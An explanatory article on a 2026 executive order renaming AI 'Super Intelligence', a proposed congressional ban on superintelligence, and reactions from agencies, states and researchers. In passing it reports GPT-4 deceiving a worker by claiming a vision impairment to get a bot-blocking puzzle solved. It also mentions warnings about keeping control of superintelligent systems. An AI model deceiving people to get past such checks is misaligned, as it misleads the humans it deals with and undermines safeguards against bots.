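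More than 800 people had signed when the statement came out, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, though all three had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Unlike the 2023 statement, which asked governments to take a danger seriously, the new one would have stopped something several companies were openly trying to build.

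### How Trump chose the name

The name "artificial intelligence" was itself partly a fundraising label. The computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and later said he had invented the term while trying to get money for the workshop.

On September 19, 2026, Trump called the name "artificial intelligence" inaccurate and asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence (Morales, 2026, *Trump Polls Public on Renaming Artificial Intelligence*). "Supreme" angered some of his religious followers, and he moved to correct the poll the next day (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down*). In another poll, which offered only "super" and "superior", "super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US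 agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Neither poll let people keep the old name, and the voters were Truth Social users, so the results don't show what Americans in general wanted.

On September 22 Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would use the new name because "artificial" made it "sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also used the race label in the speech, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. Walker reported the same day in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026) that official documents would use the name.

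In the order that followed a week later, Trump's lawyers gave a different reason, writing that today's most advanced systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". Trump's reason at the UN was about how the name sounds, while the order's is about whether it is accurate. Neither is a strong objection to "artificial", which only means that people made the thing, not that it is fake, as with artificial light.

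A third reason may matter more than the other two. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, told AFP that the White House was worried that the backlash against AI and data centres could slow economic growth and give China technological dominance. *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (eNCA, 2026), which carried the story, reports that experts doubted the new name would help. Dubé is an outsider to the White House, but his view fits polls from that autumn that found widespread fear of AI.

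### What the order requires

The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), or Executive Order 14434, has five main parts.

The executive branch must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). It's unclear what the second requirement means in practice. When an agency consults the public on a new rule, for instance, it must by law consider relevant comments, including those that use the term "AI". But the policy applies only "to the maximum extent permitted by law", which probably exempts such cases.

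**Documents that must change.** These are official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and anything else that is not a statute.

Agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts or grants to use the new term, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Trump's June order on vetting advanced models therefore keeps "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. Acts of Congress also keep the old term, since a president can't amend them.

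"Super Intelligence" covers whatever a federal statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, already defines as AI, which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". The system does not have to exceed human ability. This very broad definition suits a law that coordinates research, where leaving a technology out would do more harm than including too much.

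The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until November 28, to propose legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. He also had to recommend any further executive action (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). There seem to be no press reports of a proposal by early December, though he could have submitted one without publishing it. Wiley expects the proposal to build on Kratsios's September 23 speech to the UN Security Council, in which he argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation.

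### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump signed the order after a White House meeting with technology executives, who signed an agreement of their own that day. Stanciuc describes a page with Trump's signature beside those of Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and treats it as part of the order. But Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the agreement was a separate document, so the executives almost certainly signed that and not the order. Their signatures on the order would have looked like an endorsement of the new terminology. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that at the same event Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's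 preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has since gone further than Vance's remarks suggested. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026)), the force set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, and Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

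*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) attributes guidance on corporate compliance to a "Super Intelligence Task Force" under Clayton, but that guidance appears to have come from a separate Justice Department task force with almost the same name as the Force.

The new label probably had little to do with either body's work. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns. Those events would have put pressure on the White House whatever it called the technology. The Force's deadline also applies to "frontier developers". Since "Super Intelligence" now covers every kind of AI, officials need another term for the systems that worry them most.

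### What a ban on superintelligence would prohibit

On September 23, the day after Trump's UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Roll Call, a system would count as superintelligence if it exceeded human cognition across domains or was capable of destroying humanity. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. It would pause development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it.

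If Congress passed a one-sentence law, "Nobody may develop superintelligence", without defining the word, what the law prohibited would depend on whose definition the reader used.

| System | Bostrom's meaning | Sanders and Casar's meaning | The order's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Chess program that beats everyone | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Chatbot able to deceive its user | Allowed | Banned as a precursor | Banned |
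| Biology model able to help design a weapon that could kill everyone | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| System far better than the best people in nearly every field | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Under Bostrom's meaning, the ban would probably not cover any product on sale in December 2026. Under the order's meaning, it would prohibit spam filters, satellite navigation and credit scoring, along with the medical research Casar said he was excited about. The sponsors' meaning falls between the two, though read literally, their ban is broader than its name suggests. If a capacity to deceive is enough, the ban would cover chatbots that millions of people use. In a test before its release in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a worker it had a vision impairment so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, so the sponsors presumably had more serious deception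 in mind.

Courts today are unlikely to apply the order's definition outside it, because the definition applies only for the purposes of the order, and Sanders and Casar wrote their own. When a law leaves a word undefined, judges generally look to its ordinary meaning at the time the law passed. But several years of official use could make the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" less clear. This would become a legal problem if Congress enacted a definition like the order's and the drafters of a later law used the term without noticing that definition.

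The term causes more immediate confusion outside the courts. Trump and Xi Jinping did not define superintelligence when they discussed it in November, so an outsider can't tell whether they meant all AI or only machines that might escape human control. A promise to put guardrails on all AI is very different from a promise that covers only those machines.

Polls face a similar difficulty. The pre-election survey found that most voters opposed building superintelligent AI. Those who had learned the word from Hinton were rejecting a possible future machine, but those who had learned it from Trump might have been rejecting ChatGPT. The phrase "superintelligent AI" probably reduced the confusion, because it suggests one kind of AI. "Should the government ban Super Intelligence?" would be a much worse question, because voters could take it to mean all AI.

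Dickey, a privacy lawyer, warns that companies may have to manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings and not in others. If a federal agency asks a supplier to list the "SI" it uses, an engineer who knows the technical meaning would truthfully answer "none", while the correct answer under the order might include dozens of products. Wiley adds that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and international standards.

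### Who uses the name

California rejected the new name within a day. Giella reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on September 30 to keep saying "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". California's law on frontier models already uses the old term, so the order mostly prevents confusion among officials and signals opposition.

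In Congress, Representative Ted Lieu of California, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, guaranteed in early December that from next year Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general. He made an exception for a frontier model that is "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu was in effect defending the term's technical meaning. He can't bind other members, but that Congress would have to pass any definition Kratsios proposes.

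On October 8, Trump declared that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY". The White House itself was still using the term, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026). The menu on the web page for the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order still listed "Lead the World in AI" among the president's priorities.

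Giella reports that federal agencies have mostly complied, with lapses. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its agreement on AI supply chains, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times further down the same page. In an announcement of awards for Super Intelligence in science, the Energy Department listed 12 projects, half of which had "AI" in their names. These names are weak evidence of resistance, since scientists probably chose them before the order, and some are acronyms that would no longer work if the A became an S. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has said it is updating its communications.

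The public has been slower to adopt the term. EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026) reports that CNN data analyst Harry Enten found more Google searches for "artificial intelligence" than for "super intelligence" in all 50 states. Charles's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* (2026) presents this as a humiliation for Trump. But two months of official use was very unlikely to displace a phrase that people have known for decades, and people search for the words they expect to find on web pages, whether or not they like those words.

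### Would a new name change opinions?

The White House issued the order hoping that a better name would make AI more popular. The most direct support for this idea comes from *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer et al., 2022). In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the researchers varied what they called systems that make or support decisions, using terms such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". The choice of term affected how people saw the systems, including how complex they seemed, and how people evaluated them, including how far they trusted them. The researchers concluded that someone could choose a term strategically to influence opinion. They did not test "super intelligence", however, and a name that sounds more powerful could raise fear as easily as trust.

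The other kind of experiment compares mentioning AI with leaving it out. In 2024 the marketing researchers Cicek, Gursoy and Lu reported in the *Journal of Hospitality Marketing & Management* that people were less willing to buy a product when its description included the words "artificial intelligence". The effect was stronger for purchases that people see as risky, such as medical devices. This suggests that the White House is right that the old name puts some people off. But the words also tell people that the product uses AI, so they may be reacting to the technology rather than the name. If so, the new name would put them off too once they knew what "SI" stood for.

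The earlier tests of "killer robots" and of warnings about the end of humanity suggest that the name will have a small effect. Many people also now use chatbots themselves, so a name has less influence on what they think of AI.

Pollsters seem not to have asked Americans about the new name itself. Enten cited a poll in which 30 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI, but that figure reflects his whole record on AI, and perhaps people's general opinion of him.

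### Accurate or aspirational

Supporters of the name can point out that AI has outgrown what McCarthy had in mind in 1955. Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, told Newsweek that adopting the term acknowledges a revolution already under way. The argument has some merit, because OpenAI's models can take over a hardened computer network without human help, which very few people could do, and the word "artificial" does not convey that ability.

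This argument supports calling the most capable systems "super", which Lieu would accept once a model was close enough to the technical meaning, but it doesn't support using the name for a spam filter. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. Because the order borrows such a broad definition, the term also covers ordinary software, for which it is least accurate.

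The critics' more serious complaint is that the government has taken over a word people were using to discuss a particular danger. Jason Blazakis argues in the Talking Points Memo article that Trump has entered a dispute between those who expect superintelligence to bring abundance and those who expect it to destroy humanity. In November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Officials who have to call every chatbot "SI" will find it harder to pass on that warning clearly.

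The loss may turn out to be modest. Campaigners can say "smarter-than-human AI", which needs no explanation, and a few extra words would make most bills clear. The name could even help campaigners, because each official use reminds people that the government expects these machines to surpass humans. Trump said in early December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful".

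It's too early to say which effect will be larger, or whether businesses and newspapers will adopt the name. The next president could reverse the order unless Congress writes the term into law first. A pollster could cheaply test the name's effect on opinion by asking half of a sample about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "Super Intelligence". But many people now associate the second name with Trump, so the poll would partly measure what they think of him.
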